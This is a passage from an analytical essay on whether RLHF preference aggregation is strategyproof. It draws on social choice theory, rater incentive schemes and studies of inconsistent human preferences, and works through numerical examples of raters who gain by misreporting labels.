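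Bossert and Sprumont (2014), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*, found several classes of rules that meet a weaker standard. Under this standard, a lie is profitable only if it moves the result to a ranking between the honest result and the liar's own ranking. The new result must agree with the liar on every pair where the honest result did, and on at least one more. A lie that gains agreement on three pairs but loses it on one does not count as profitable. The Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings, meets this standard for any number of alternatives.

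If a lie counts as profitable whenever it reduces the distance between the result and the voter's true ranking, the Kemeny rule is still strategyproof with up to three alternatives, given suitable tie-breaking, but not with four. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Eberl and Lederer, 2026) gives an example with five voters in which the honest result is d, a, b, c. One voter's true ranking is b, c, d, a, which is at distance 4 from that result. If she swaps b and c on her ballot, the result becomes c, d, a, b, which is at distance 3 from her true ranking.

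Eberl and Lederer also proved that with five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, no strategyproof ranking rule both treats all voters alike and respects unanimous preferences. The same holds for four alternatives when the number of voters is a multiple of four. They proved the smallest cases by computer. With two voters and five alternatives, there are 14,400 possible combinations of ballots, and a rule must assign one of 120 rankings to each. Eberl and Lederer wrote the requirements as a logical formula with about 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in less than a minute that no rule could satisfy them all. They then extended the result to larger elections by induction and checked the whole proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

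The theorem does not cover every case. For four alternatives, researchers have found suitable rules for two, three and five voters. With five or more alternatives and an odd number of voters, Eberl and Lederer prove an impossibility only by also requiring the rule to follow any preference that all but one voter share. This requirement is mild when there are many voters. Athanasoglou and colleagues found strategyproof rules without a full dictator for any number of alternatives, but these rules give one voter outsize influence.

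We could also drop the requirement that the result be a consistent ranking. *Strategy-proof preference rules* shows that voting on each pair separately is then strategyproof. The collective result may contain cycles, with a above b, b above c, and c above a. This option isn't available with a standard reward model, which gives each response a number, because ranking responses by number can't produce a cycle.

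Standard reward learning is closely related to the Borda count, a ranking rule that does badly on this test. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each response can have any score and the raters' preferences over all pairs are known, the best-fitting scores rank the responses by Borda count. Suppose the Borda ranking is c, b, a, with c one point ahead of b, and a voter's true ranking is a, b, c. The result disagrees with her on every pair. If she falsely reports b, a, c, then b ties with c and may win the tie-break, in which case the result agrees with her true ranking on one pair.

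Eberl and Lederer measure manipulability by how many times more pairs a voter can get right by lying than by being honest. For the Borda count, this ratio has no upper limit, since an honest voter may get no pairs right. For the Kemeny rule, the largest possible ratio grows with the number of alternatives and is between 35 and 45 when there are ten.

These results may not apply directly to RLHF, because raters may not judge rankings by Kemeny distance. Athanasoglou and colleagues give the example of a professor who ranks three job candidates A, B, C. The collective rankings B, A, C and A, C, B each reverse one pair, so they are equally distant from his own. But if the department will hire the highest-ranked candidate who is available, he has more reason to want A, C, B, which keeps his favourite on top. Similarly, a trained model mostly gives responses with high scores, so a rater has little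 reason to care about the order of two responses that it will almost never give.

Athanasoglou and colleagues cite Bonkoungou's 2018 finding that even when voters differ in how they compare imperfect rankings, a strategyproof rule that treats all the alternatives alike must be dictatorial. The result assumes that if one ranking lies between a voter's own ranking and another, the voter prefers it to the other.

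### When the result is a set of scores

The policy depends on the gaps between the responses' scores as well as their ranking. Suppose training reaches the exact optimum, the starting model gives two responses equally often, and β, which controls the penalty for drifting from that model, is 1. If the better response leads by 0.2 points, the trained model gives it with probability 0.550. If different labels reduce the lead to 0.1, the probability falls to 0.525. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a procedure that picked the top response would return the same one, but the policy has changed.

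In an election, a vote matters only near a tie. If A leads B by 60 votes to 40, one voter switching sides does not change the result. But if 60 out of 100 raters prefer A to B in the example above, the trained model answers A 60% of the time, and one switch lowers this to 59%. In RLHF, each label nearly always has some small effect, at least when the drift penalty is substantial. With β at 100, a lead of either 0.2 or 0.1 would give the better response a probability above 0.9999, and RLHF would behave much more like an election.

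With two responses, this gives a rater no reason to mark the one she likes less as better, since that would only make it more common, but with three responses a false label can help her. Suppose ten raters each compare all three pairs of responses A, B and C. Three raters rank them A, B, C, five rank them B, A, C, one ranks them C, A, B, and one ranks them C, B, A. The starting model gives each response equally often, and β is again 1. One of the three raters who rank A first values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0. She falsely marks C as better than B.

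| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the liar | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Comparisons won, honest labels | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| Comparisons won, after the lie | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Probability, honest labels | 37.8% | 51.3% | 10.9% |
| Probability, after the lie | 39.8% | 46.0% | 14.2% |

In a Borda election, her lie would change nothing, because B would still win. In RLHF, the lie takes probability away from B, and some of it goes to A. The average value to her of the model's answers rises from 0.429 to 0.444. If she valued B at 0.5, the same lie would lower that average from 0.634 to 0.628, so she would do better to be honest.

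As Dai and Fleisig point out, RLHF does not simply pick a winner. This can make more lies effective, because a rater can have some influence even without a near-tie. But her gain may be tiny, especially when her label is one of many thousands, and she still has to work out which lie would help.

The example does not contradict Wojtowicz and colleagues' finding that pooled RLHF is strategyproof when raters always mark the response they prefer. In their setting, the trained model faces the same two-way choices as the raters did, whereas in the example it chooses among three responses at once. A false label about B and C can therefore change how often it answers A.

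## Do raters care what the finished model does?

The rater who gained by lying about B and C wanted the model to answer A. Many people who label data for AI companies may have no such preference. A company hires these *guideline-following raters* to judge which response better meets its written instructions, and they may never use the model they help to train. *Stakeholders*, such as users, activists and firms, do care how the finished model behaves. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about people with preferences over outcomes, so it describes stakeholders. The economics of employment better describes guideline-following raters, who have different incentives.

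### What companies ask paid raters to do

Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) uses leaked documents to show how contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to help OpenAI improve its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, these contractors judge whether a response answers the user's question, and whether it flatters the user, sounds patronizing or overuses emojis. ChatGPT is allowed to say that it found information, but not that it has experience as a chef. In Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, contractors sum up in one sentence what the user wants, compare four responses, and note at least three points on which they match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI expects. They then score each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justify their choice in writing.

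None of these steps requires her to say how she would like ChatGPT to behave. OpenAI has already decided that flattery is bad. She only decides whether a particular response is flattering, so a contractor who enjoys flattery can still do the job well.

Her pay also doesn't seem to depend on how the model turns out. One Project Lily contractor reported earning over $50 an hour. Mercor, which pays the project's contractors, told CBS News that its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* cites a listing for psychiatric expertise at up to $350 an hour. For the dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the contracting firm Scale AI based pay on factors including project, skill and local cost of living.

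Paid raters do have reasons to cheat, but these mostly concern time and money, and don't depend on having an opinion about the model's behaviour. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelance communications expert describes a client that cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Under those terms, a rater who reads every response carefully may not get paid. In International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, contractors said that colleagues used AI for their rating work "all the time" and often lost their jobs over it. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite research showing that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lied about their background or equipment to get better-paid tasks.

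### Opportunity and incentive

People can still vote strategically when a group is answering questions of judgement. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) study groups that combine their members' answers to connected yes-or-no questions. They distinguish an opportunity to manipulate the result, which depends only on the rule for combining answers, from an incentive to do so, which also depends on what the members want.

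Their main example is a university committee that grants tenure to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. The same problem could arise with three raters and a guideline that a response is acceptable if it answers the question and contains no flattery.

| | Answers the question? | Free of flattery? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
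| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose the company takes a majority vote on each criterion and accepts the response if it passes both. The response passes, although two of the three raters think it unacceptable. Rater 3 can get it rejected by falsely reporting that it is flattering, because it then fails the second criterion by two votes to one.

So rater 3 has an opportunity to manipulate. She has an incentive to do so if she cares only about the final verdict (Dietrich and List call this being "outcome-oriented"). If she cares only about the group's judgements on the criteria ("reason-oriented"), she has no incentive, because her lie would make the group wrong about flattery. The company could remove the opportunity by having raters vote only on whether the response is acceptable, but then it would get no collective judgement on either criterion.

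Dietrich and List show that a rule leaves no opportunity to manipulate exactly when the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and extra support for an answer never makes the group abandon it. They also prove an analogue of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If the questions are closely enough connected, and the group must give a complete and consistent set of answers and be able to answer each question either way, then every rule except a dictatorship leaves an opportunity to manipulate.

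The analogue covers cases like the one in the table if the raters also judge the rule that links the criteria to the verdict. If the company fixes that rule, it can avoid the problem by recording a yes, on any criterion or on the verdict, only when every rater says yes. The group's answers are then always consistent, and no rater can bring any of them closer to her own by lying, but one harsh rater can fail any response.

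Dietrich and List's result also covers people who only want the right answer. A doctor who rates medical answers may be sure that her colleagues are wrong about a drug, and want the model to get it right. She could then have a reason to misreport her view on one question to correct the group's answer to another. So the theorem can still apply when raters are answering questions of judgement rather than taste.

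A rater has no reason to manipulate the collective result if she doesn't care about it. Dietrich and List consider only preferences about what the group concludes, and point out that these need not follow from a person's own beliefs. The owner of an oil company may believe that carbon emissions warm the planet and still want a panel to deny it, because a tax depends on the panel's finding. A rater who cares only about whether her own answer is right, or whether she gets paid for it, has no preference about what the group concludes, so any procedure is strategyproof for her.

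A rater who doesn't care what the finished model does has no reason to misreport her preferences to influence it, but she would do equally well by tossing a coin. The AI company therefore has to give her a reason to read the responses.

### Paying for effort

Economists treat this as a *principal–agent* problem. One party, the principal, hires another, the agent, whose effort it cannot directly observe. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) both apply such models to preference labels. The company chooses a contract, and the rater then chooses how careful to be in order to maximise

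$$U = G(w) - E(\theta),$$

where w is her pay, G(w) is what that pay is worth to her, θ describes how she works, and E(θ) is the cost of that effort to her. The policy π does not appear in this formula, whereas it was the only thing that mattered to the raters in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model.

Golden questions are comparisons to which the company already knows the right answer. Suppose that a rater values the effort of reading a comparison carefully at 30 cents, and that careful reading gives the right answer 90% of the time, while guessing takes no effort and is right half the time. With a flat fee, she does better by guessing. Now suppose that one comparison in ten is a golden question, which she can't recognise, and the company pays a bonus for each one she gets right. Careful reading raises her expected earnings per comparison by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 4%, of the bonus, so the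 bonus has to exceed $7.50 to make reading worthwhile. If the company could check every comparison, the bonus would only have to exceed 75 cents.

Often no one knows the right answer, but a company can still compare raters with one another. Paying them just to agree works poorly, because they could all click the left-hand response every time and agree perfectly. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) discusses a scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh that avoids this. In its simplest form, it rewards two raters for agreeing on the same comparison and subtracts how often their answers match on different comparisons. If each rater is right 80% of the time, and the better response is equally likely to be on the left or the right, they agree on 68% of shared comparisons and match on 50% of different ones, for a net score of 0.18. If both always click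 left, they match 100% of the time on both and score zero.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) propose a scheme of this kind for RLHF, called Acyclic Peer Agreement. In their model, raters choose both how hard to work and whether to report truthfully. The scheme is still a research proposal. They set out three properties that a good scheme should have and write that they "hope to prove" theirs can satisfy all three.

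Payments like these don't contradict Gibbard's theorem. Such a rater cares only about her own pay, and the company can safely assume that she prefers more of it, so her preferences are restricted. Peer schemes also aim for less than strategyproofness. They make honesty a rater's best choice if the others are honest, but not necessarily if they aren't.

Under these schemes, a rater with unusual views may earn more by guessing what others will answer than by giving her own answer. Agreement can matter even when pay doesn't depend on it. In the dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people score each pair of responses, and the developers keep the three scores that agree most and average them. Suppose scores run from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and three raters give −1, 0 and 1. A fourth rater thinks the second response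 is much better. If she gives 3, the developers discard her score and the average is 0. If she gives 1, they keep 0, 1 and 1, and the average rounds to 1. A stakeholder who wants the second response to win therefore gains by understating her view. A paid rater who worries that outliers will lose their jobs might give the same false score even if she doesn't care which response wins.

### Raters who want influence

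Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study raters who are neither paid nor indifferent. Each rater reports how likely she thinks it is that customers will prefer one response to another, and she wants her reports to carry as much weight as possible over many rounds of training. After each round, the company observes which response customers actually preferred and updates her weight:

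$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\Big(1-\alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat p_{ij}-p_j)^2\Big).$$

Here $\hat p_{ij}$ is rater i's report on comparison j, $p_j$ is 1 or 0 depending on what customers preferred, m is the number of comparisons in the round, and α sets how severe the penalty is.

This makes honest reporting a rater's best strategy. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first response. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates by reporting 1, it rises to 0.3, so she loses more weight on average.

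Under the standard practice of averaging everyone's reports equally, the company never learns which rater is most accurate. Taking the median report doesn't solve this problem. A median is strategyproof in many settings where people want the result to be close to their own view, but Hao and Duan's raters want their own report to be selected. They all converge on the same number, which need not reflect what any of them believes. Whether the median encourages honesty therefore depends on what the raters want.

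Hao and Duan say that their raters want to pull the model towards their own preferences, but their formula for a rater's utility only adds up her weights. The mechanism therefore guarantees honesty only from raters who want influence for its own sake. A rater who wants to use her influence could report honestly for 99 rounds to build up her weight and then lie in the hundredth and final round, when lying can no longer reduce it.

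The method also requires something to check the reports against. Hao and Duan (2026) apply it to questions such as whether a road is congested, which a navigation company can later verify with data from nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads. They note that this kind of verification is unavailable for generic crowdsourcing tasks. It would also be hard to find data that could verify whether a chatbot's answer about abortion was balanced.

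### Users, activists and firms

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses to their own prompt and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no obligation to choose carefully. A company can't easily add test questions with known answers, because the users write the prompts.

Cai and Li instead suggest generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If a share p of people would prefer the stronger model's response to a prompt, they assume that a given user picks it with probability

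$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(p - \tfrac12),$$

where η measures her attentiveness and lies between 0 and 1. If p averages 70%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a careless one 50%. The company can estimate each user's η from her history and discard labels from careless users.

This approach can detect careless users but is not designed to detect strategic ones. A user who deliberately picked the worse response every time would have a negative η, which the model does not allow. A user who lied more selectively could go unnoticed. For example, an attentive user who reversed her honest choice on the 5 prompts in every 100 that concern politics would still pick the stronger model about 68% of the time.

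Users may often have little reason to lie. *Aggregation*, the Stanford textbook chapter, distinguishes *private* preferences, which concern only what a person receives, from *nosy* preferences, which concern what others receive. A user who only wants good answers to her own cooking questions doesn't care how the model answers other people's questions about politics. Labeling her own prompts honestly will usually serve her well enough.

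Someone who wants a chatbot to refuse everyone's requests for bomb-making instructions has a nosy preference, and so does an activist who wants it to give everyone her side of an argument. A firm that wants a chatbot to recommend its products also cares about what strangers read. People like these most closely resemble the voters in the theorem, because they care about the model's behaviour as a whole. They may also have the strongest reasons to learn how their labels affect it.

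Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, is a rating system built for people who take sides. *Aggregation* describes how it estimates each rater's ideological position from her ratings and selects notes that people with opposing positions find helpful. A partisan therefore can't get a note approved just by recruiting allies. But the system uses a rater's ratings of some notes to interpret her ratings of others, which breaks Dietrich and List's condition that the outcome on each question depend only on answers to that question. Their result therefore implies that the system can be manipulated. For example, a left-wing rater could praise a few right-wing notes to look conservative, so that her later support for a left-wing note seems to come from the other side.

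### When there is no settled preference to misreport

The idea of a false report assumes that a rater has a true preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have none. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Some had no opinion but answered anyway. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, and small changes in wording can alter it.

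Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

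In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical both times. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as cases where the rater had no real preference, and 14 as cases where the rater had constructed a preference on the spot. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

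When they removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. According to the abstract, this filtering also shifted mean ratings by over 13 points. In the main text, however, the figure is the gap between two groups of raters. Those with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the rest did. Removing one group would normally shift the overall mean by less than that gap.

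Ghafouri and colleagues take the gap as evidence that inconsistent ratings are biased towards leniency. The scale could explain part of the gap. Someone who answers at random averages about 50, and so looks lenient wherever careful raters average well above 50. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and looks strict. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

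The figures also don't show that most RLHF labels are empty. The 25 cases without a real preference are out of the 44 in which the scores had already differed by at least 15 points, not out of all labels. Both datasets contain numerical scores, and a person whose scores drift may still reliably choose the better of two responses side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are mainly concerned about questions of values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral, where the evidence is more worrying.

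For those questions, it is hard to say what counts as a false label. If a rater has no view about which response is better, neither label is honest or dishonest. If her view depends on the wording, the same label could be honest under one wording and false under another. A definition of strategyproofness that compares a true report with a false one therefore can't be applied to these questions.

Gibbard's version for game forms avoids this difficulty because it only requires people to have preferences over outcomes, which here are finished models. A rater may have no idea which of two greetings is better and still firmly want the chatbot to favour her political party. If labelling the greetings a certain way would make that more likely, she has a reason to do it.

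Consistency checks can't separate strategic raters from sincere ones either. A strategic rater who always labels according to the same false preferences will pass every check, while a sincere but undecided rater will fail. If a company filters out inconsistent raters, strategic labels could make up a larger share of the remaining labels.

### Paid raters with opinions of their own

Many real raters belong partly to both groups. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter interviewed by CBS News, spends 30 hours a week training chatbots to write, following a client's instructions for pay. She also cares about the result, and asked whether people want AI to be good "because it's being trained by good people, or not?" Other screenwriters fear that AI will replace them, which would give them a motive to train it badly. One contractor told 404 Media that they sometimes chose the worst output on purpose, but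 didn't give a political or strategic reason.

The guidelines determine how far a paid rater can act on her opinions. Suppose a company audits 5% of labels, and a label that clearly breaks the guidelines costs the rater $20 in lost work if it is audited. Each such label then costs her $1 on average, which may be more than she would pay for a tiny influence on a chatbot's politics. But if the guidelines allow either answer, she can follow her own views without risking lost work.

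Guidelines often leave such room. Futurism reports that Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to train models such as Anthropic's Claude, had guidelines on medical advice, hate speech and violence, which raters are likely to have opinions about. One contractor on Project Lily complained that its guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Even a stable guideline has to use words like "helpful", which Ghafouri and colleagues note could mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A rater who sincerely reads it as "supportive" would give the same labels as one who chooses that reading because she wants a warmer chatbot.

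If guidelines left no such room and every rater followed them, the raters would have no influence of their own, and whoever wrote the guidelines would decide how the model behaves. A company that wrote them by itself would be a dictator in the theorem's sense, so the procedure would be trivially strategyproof.

### Voting on principles

Constitutional AI takes this further by having an AI model compare responses according to a written list of principles. The AI rater is meant to have no preference beyond applying the list, so the people with a stake are those who wrote it. If they disagree, they need some way to settle on a text, and the theorem could apply to that process even though it has little bearing on the labelling.

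A company could also let the public choose the principles, for example by publishing five rival constitutions and promising to adopt the one that gets the most votes. This fits the theorem much better than paid labelling does. The voters have a stake in the result, there are five definite outcomes, no chance is involved, and a person could plausibly rank the five in any order. Plurality voting is manipulable because someone whose favourite constitution cannot win may do better by voting for her second choice.

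The company might instead hold a separate yes-or-no vote on each principle. Each vote has only two outcomes, and majority rule is strategyproof if voters' preferences are *separable*, meaning that whether a person wants one principle doesn't depend on which others pass. This is a strong assumption. Suppose one principle requires the chatbot to answer all medical questions, and another requires it to recommend a doctor whenever it gives medical advice. A voter may want the first only if the second passes. Her best vote on the first depends on the result of the second, so she has no dominant strategy.

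A vote on principles affects the model only indirectly, because the company has to interpret the principles and an AI rater has to apply them to millions of cases that no voter considered. A voter who cares about the chatbot's behaviour, and not the wording of its constitution, has to predict both steps before she can tell which vote serves her best. If the company treats the vote as advice it can ignore, the company is still the dictator, although voters may have reasons to exaggerate to persuade it.

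Public votes also make the problem of missing preferences worse in one respect. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their argument to the principles behind constitutional AI, and note that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. A member of the public may care a lot about how chatbots treat people like her and still have no settled view on whether a chatbot should "respect autonomy".

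## What changes when raters compare samples rather than whole models?

Voters in an election rank the possible outcomes, but raters in RLHF compare two responses, and training then chooses a policy that will answer many prompts no rater has seen. Conitzer and colleagues noted this mismatch and also help explain why developers accept it. They want feedback to be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. If people ranked neural networks by inspecting their weights, their feedback would be usable, but neither natural nor informative.

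The theorem about ranked ballots does not cover RLHF as it stands, because raters compare samples rather than whole policies. Preferring one greeting to another does not rank policies, since two policies might greet users identically and differ in everything else.

Gibbard's general theorem still applies, because it allows any kind of action. The process that turns labels into a policy is a game form, including the choice of response pairs, the reward model and the penalty for drift. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly describes feedback as "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed". Suppose training can produce at least three policies, raters might rank them in any order, and no rater is a dictator. Then at least one rater has no dominant strategy for some ranking she might hold.

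This result does not depend on a definition of honesty. Vlek explains that we can call a game form manipulable only after adding a rule that matches each person's preferences to an honest strategy. The rule is obvious in an election, but someone has to choose one for RLHF. The theorem holds for any choice, so if a rater has no dominant strategy, her honest strategy will sometimes do worse than another. Honesty can also be a mistake for a rater who has a dominant strategy, even if she is the only rater.

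### A lone rater who gains by lying

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in one, two or three paragraphs, and a single rater trains it. She likes two paragraphs best, then one, then three. The reward model can only score a response by multiplying its number of paragraphs by a weight w, which training sets between −1 and 1. Developers show the rater a one-paragraph response and a two-paragraph response and ask which is better.

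| | Honest label | False label |
|---|---|---|
| Response she marks as better | Two paragraphs | One paragraph |
| Learned weight w | 1 | −1 |
| Scores for one, two and three paragraphs | 1, 2, 3 | −1, −2, −3 |
| Highest-scoring response | Three paragraphs | One paragraph |
| Her opinion of it | Worst | Second best |

If the rater labels honestly, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher and the policy gives the answer she likes least, whereas with a false label it gives her second choice.

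The false label also helps the rater if the drift penalty keeps the policy from always giving the highest-scoring response. Suppose the starting model uses each length equally often and β is 1. After the honest label, the trained model writes one paragraph 9% of the time, two paragraphs 24% and three paragraphs 67%. The false label swaps the figures for one and three paragraphs and leaves two paragraphs at 24%, so she does better with it if she prefers one paragraph to three.

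The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not describe this problem, because only two policies are reachable and the lone rater has no rival's labels to counter. She can force either policy, so she is a dictator in Gibbard's sense, and her dominant strategy is to mark the shorter response. The theorem allows a lone rater to have a dominant strategy, but it does not imply that this strategy is honest.

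This happens because the reward model can't represent a preference for medium length. If it could score each length separately, her honest label would raise the score for two paragraphs above the score for one without changing the score for three. With a linear score, that label also changes the score for three paragraphs, which she never saw.

The result also depends on which pairs she compares. If developers show her the two- and three-paragraph responses, her honest label favours the shorter one, and the model writes one paragraph, which is the best she can get from this reward model. The same happens if she compares all three pairs once, because two of her three honest labels favour the shorter response. But if developers show her the one- and two-paragraph pair more than three times as often as each of the other pairs, honest labels again lead to three-paragraph answers, and collecting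 more labels in the same proportions will not change that.

Real reward models are much more flexible than this, but they still have to give some different responses the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that a reward model scores responses through a learned representation, so any two responses with the same representation must get the same score. In one of their examples, raters prefer response 3 to response 1 in two-thirds of comparisons. A reward model that represents only one of the responses' two features scores both the same, so it predicts 50%. If the comparisons come from a single rater with consistent values, a rich enough representation removes this kind of error, because her values provide scores that fit all her comparisons. The example about paragraphs is deliberately crude, and doesn't show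 how often honest labels backfire in a real training run.

Lying doesn't always help when the model is limited. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) cites a 2010 result about fitting a model to numbers that people report. Suppose each person supplies one data point and only cares how close the fitted line comes to her true value at that point. If the line minimises the sum of absolute errors, no one gains by misreporting. Someone whose point lies above the line can't pull it up by reporting a higher number, because this fit doesn't change when a point moves further away on the same side. The rater in the length example differs because she cares about a response she did not label.

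A person can also gain from a false answer when it affects which questions come next. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) describes an experiment in which Alice wants to know how much Bob values a coin flip that pays either a dollar or nothing. She offers him a sure amount instead and raises it until he accepts. She then picks one of his choices at random and gives him what he chose.

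Suppose the offers start at 10 cents and rise by 10 cents at a time, and Bob values the coin flip at 50 cents. If he accepts 50 cents, he gets something worth 50 cents to him whichever choice Alice draws. If he holds out for 60 cents, he has a one-in-six chance of getting it and otherwise plays the coin flip, so holding out is worth almost 52 cents to him on average. Echenique and Prasad show that, under fairly mild assumptions, Alice can still work out Bob's true value from his false answer.

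RLHF could create a similar incentive if developers collect labels during training, since early labels would then affect which responses raters see later. The parallel is loose, though, because Bob wants the money that later questions offer, whereas a stakeholder wants to influence the finished model.

### What counts as an honest label?

So far, an honest label has mostly meant one that picks the response the rater thinks is better. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead call a rater honest if she labels at the Bradley–Terry rates, even though some of her labels will then favour the response she likes less.

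A very careful rater can be honest under one definition but not the other. Suppose she values response A one point above response B, compares them a hundred times and marks A every time. Each label is honest under the first definition. Under Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition, she is misreporting, because she labels like someone with a much stronger preference.

Wojtowicz and colleagues write that a strategyproof method must prevent people from gaining by exaggerating how strong their preferences are. But when a rater compares just two responses, exaggerating means more consistently marking the one she prefers, which many companies would consider careful work.

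Kleine Buening and colleagues also exclude raters who flip labels after drawing them. Suppose the rater who values A one point above B compares them ten times and happens to mark A only five times. Her honest labels would favour A about seven times in ten on average. If she changed two labels from B to A, her data would describe her preferences better, so it would be odd to call this manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that allowing such changes would blur the line between manipulation and "post hoc noise correction". In their model, a rater therefore chooses the weights she will label by before she draws any labels.

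That makes the theory simpler, but real raters choose individual labels. A rater who changes two labels from B to A may be correcting mistakes or exaggerating, and the company sees the same data either way.

Which response a rater thinks is better can also differ from what she wants the model to learn. Dai and Fleisig give the example of someone who prefers longer responses and responses without gendered stereotypes, but cares more about the model learning to avoid stereotypes. Suppose she sees a long, thorough response with a mild stereotype and a short response without one. She may honestly think the long response is better overall, yet get a model she likes more by marking the short one as better.

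Defining an honest label as whichever label leads to the model the rater likes best would avoid these difficulties, but it would make every training procedure strategyproof by definition, because any lie that led to a model she preferred would count as honest. The rater would also have to predict the results of training before she could answer honestly.

### Why the median method still rewards exaggeration

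Kleine Buening and colleagues designed their median method to make honesty nearly optimal. It estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. They assume that training can adjust each feature independently, so only the sign of each feature's median weight matters.

If the method had everyone's weights, no rater could gain by lying. Suppose a rater likes warmth, so her weight on it is positive. If the median weight on warmth is also positive, the model is already as warm as possible. If the median is negative, she is above it, and reporting a higher weight will not change it.

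The method infers the weights from a limited number of labels, so it can get the sign wrong. Suppose the other raters are evenly split over warmth, so one rater's estimated weight decides whether the model becomes warm or cold. Her true weight is 0.1, and she labels eleven comparisons in which one response is warmer by one unit. If she labels honestly in Kleine Buening and colleagues' sense, she marks the warmer response 52.5% of the time. The chance that most of her labels favour the colder response, and that the method therefore makes the model cold, is then 43%. She can reduce this chance to below 0.1% by labelling as though her weight were 2, so she has a reason to exaggerate even if she only wants to keep the method from reversing her preference.

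This simple calculation leaves out a safety margin. The full method considers every set of weights reasonably consistent with the labels and picks the policy with the best worst case. When a rater's honest labels leave it unclear whether she likes warmth at all, the method may make the model neither warm nor cold. She can remove that doubt by exaggerating her preference in her labels.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the amount that rater i can gain by misreporting is at most

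$$\text{const}\cdot \kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons that each rater labels. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit, provided that they are equally informative.

The number $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the policies that training could produce. Suppose a policy can set detail and warmth anywhere from −1 to 1, and each comparison varies one of them by one unit. If half the comparisons vary detail and half vary warmth, $\kappa_i$ is 2. If only one in a hundred varies warmth, $\kappa_i$ is about 10, so the limit on the gain from lying is five times as high. If none varies warmth, the labels contain no information about whether the rater likes it, however many she provides.

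Theoretical guarantees for this kind of training usually require the data to cover only the best policy well. Here the data must cover every policy well, because a liar could steer training towards any of them. A rater's coverage depends on the pairs she sees and not on her answers, so she can't change it, but developers can weaken her incentive to exaggerate by choosing the pairs well.

This guarantee doesn't cover the lone rater in the length example because her values are not linear. She prefers two paragraphs to both one and three, and no weight on length alone can express that. More data reduces sampling error but doesn't enable the reward model to represent her preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues set both problems aside by assuming that their strategyproof methods receive each person's weights directly.

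### Does corrective mislabelling harm anyone?

A false label is *corrective* if it offsets a mistake that training would otherwise make about the rater's own preferences. One test is whether she would still want to give the false label if she were the only rater, as the rater in the length example would.

Conitzer and colleagues describe a lie that fails this test. Three evaluators score a response from 0 to 10, and the result is the average. The first evaluator thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two each give it a 6. If she answers honestly, the average is 5. If she gives it a 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to her view and further from theirs. If she were the only evaluator, she could give it a 3, so her lie counteracts the others' opinions rather than correcting a mistake about hers.

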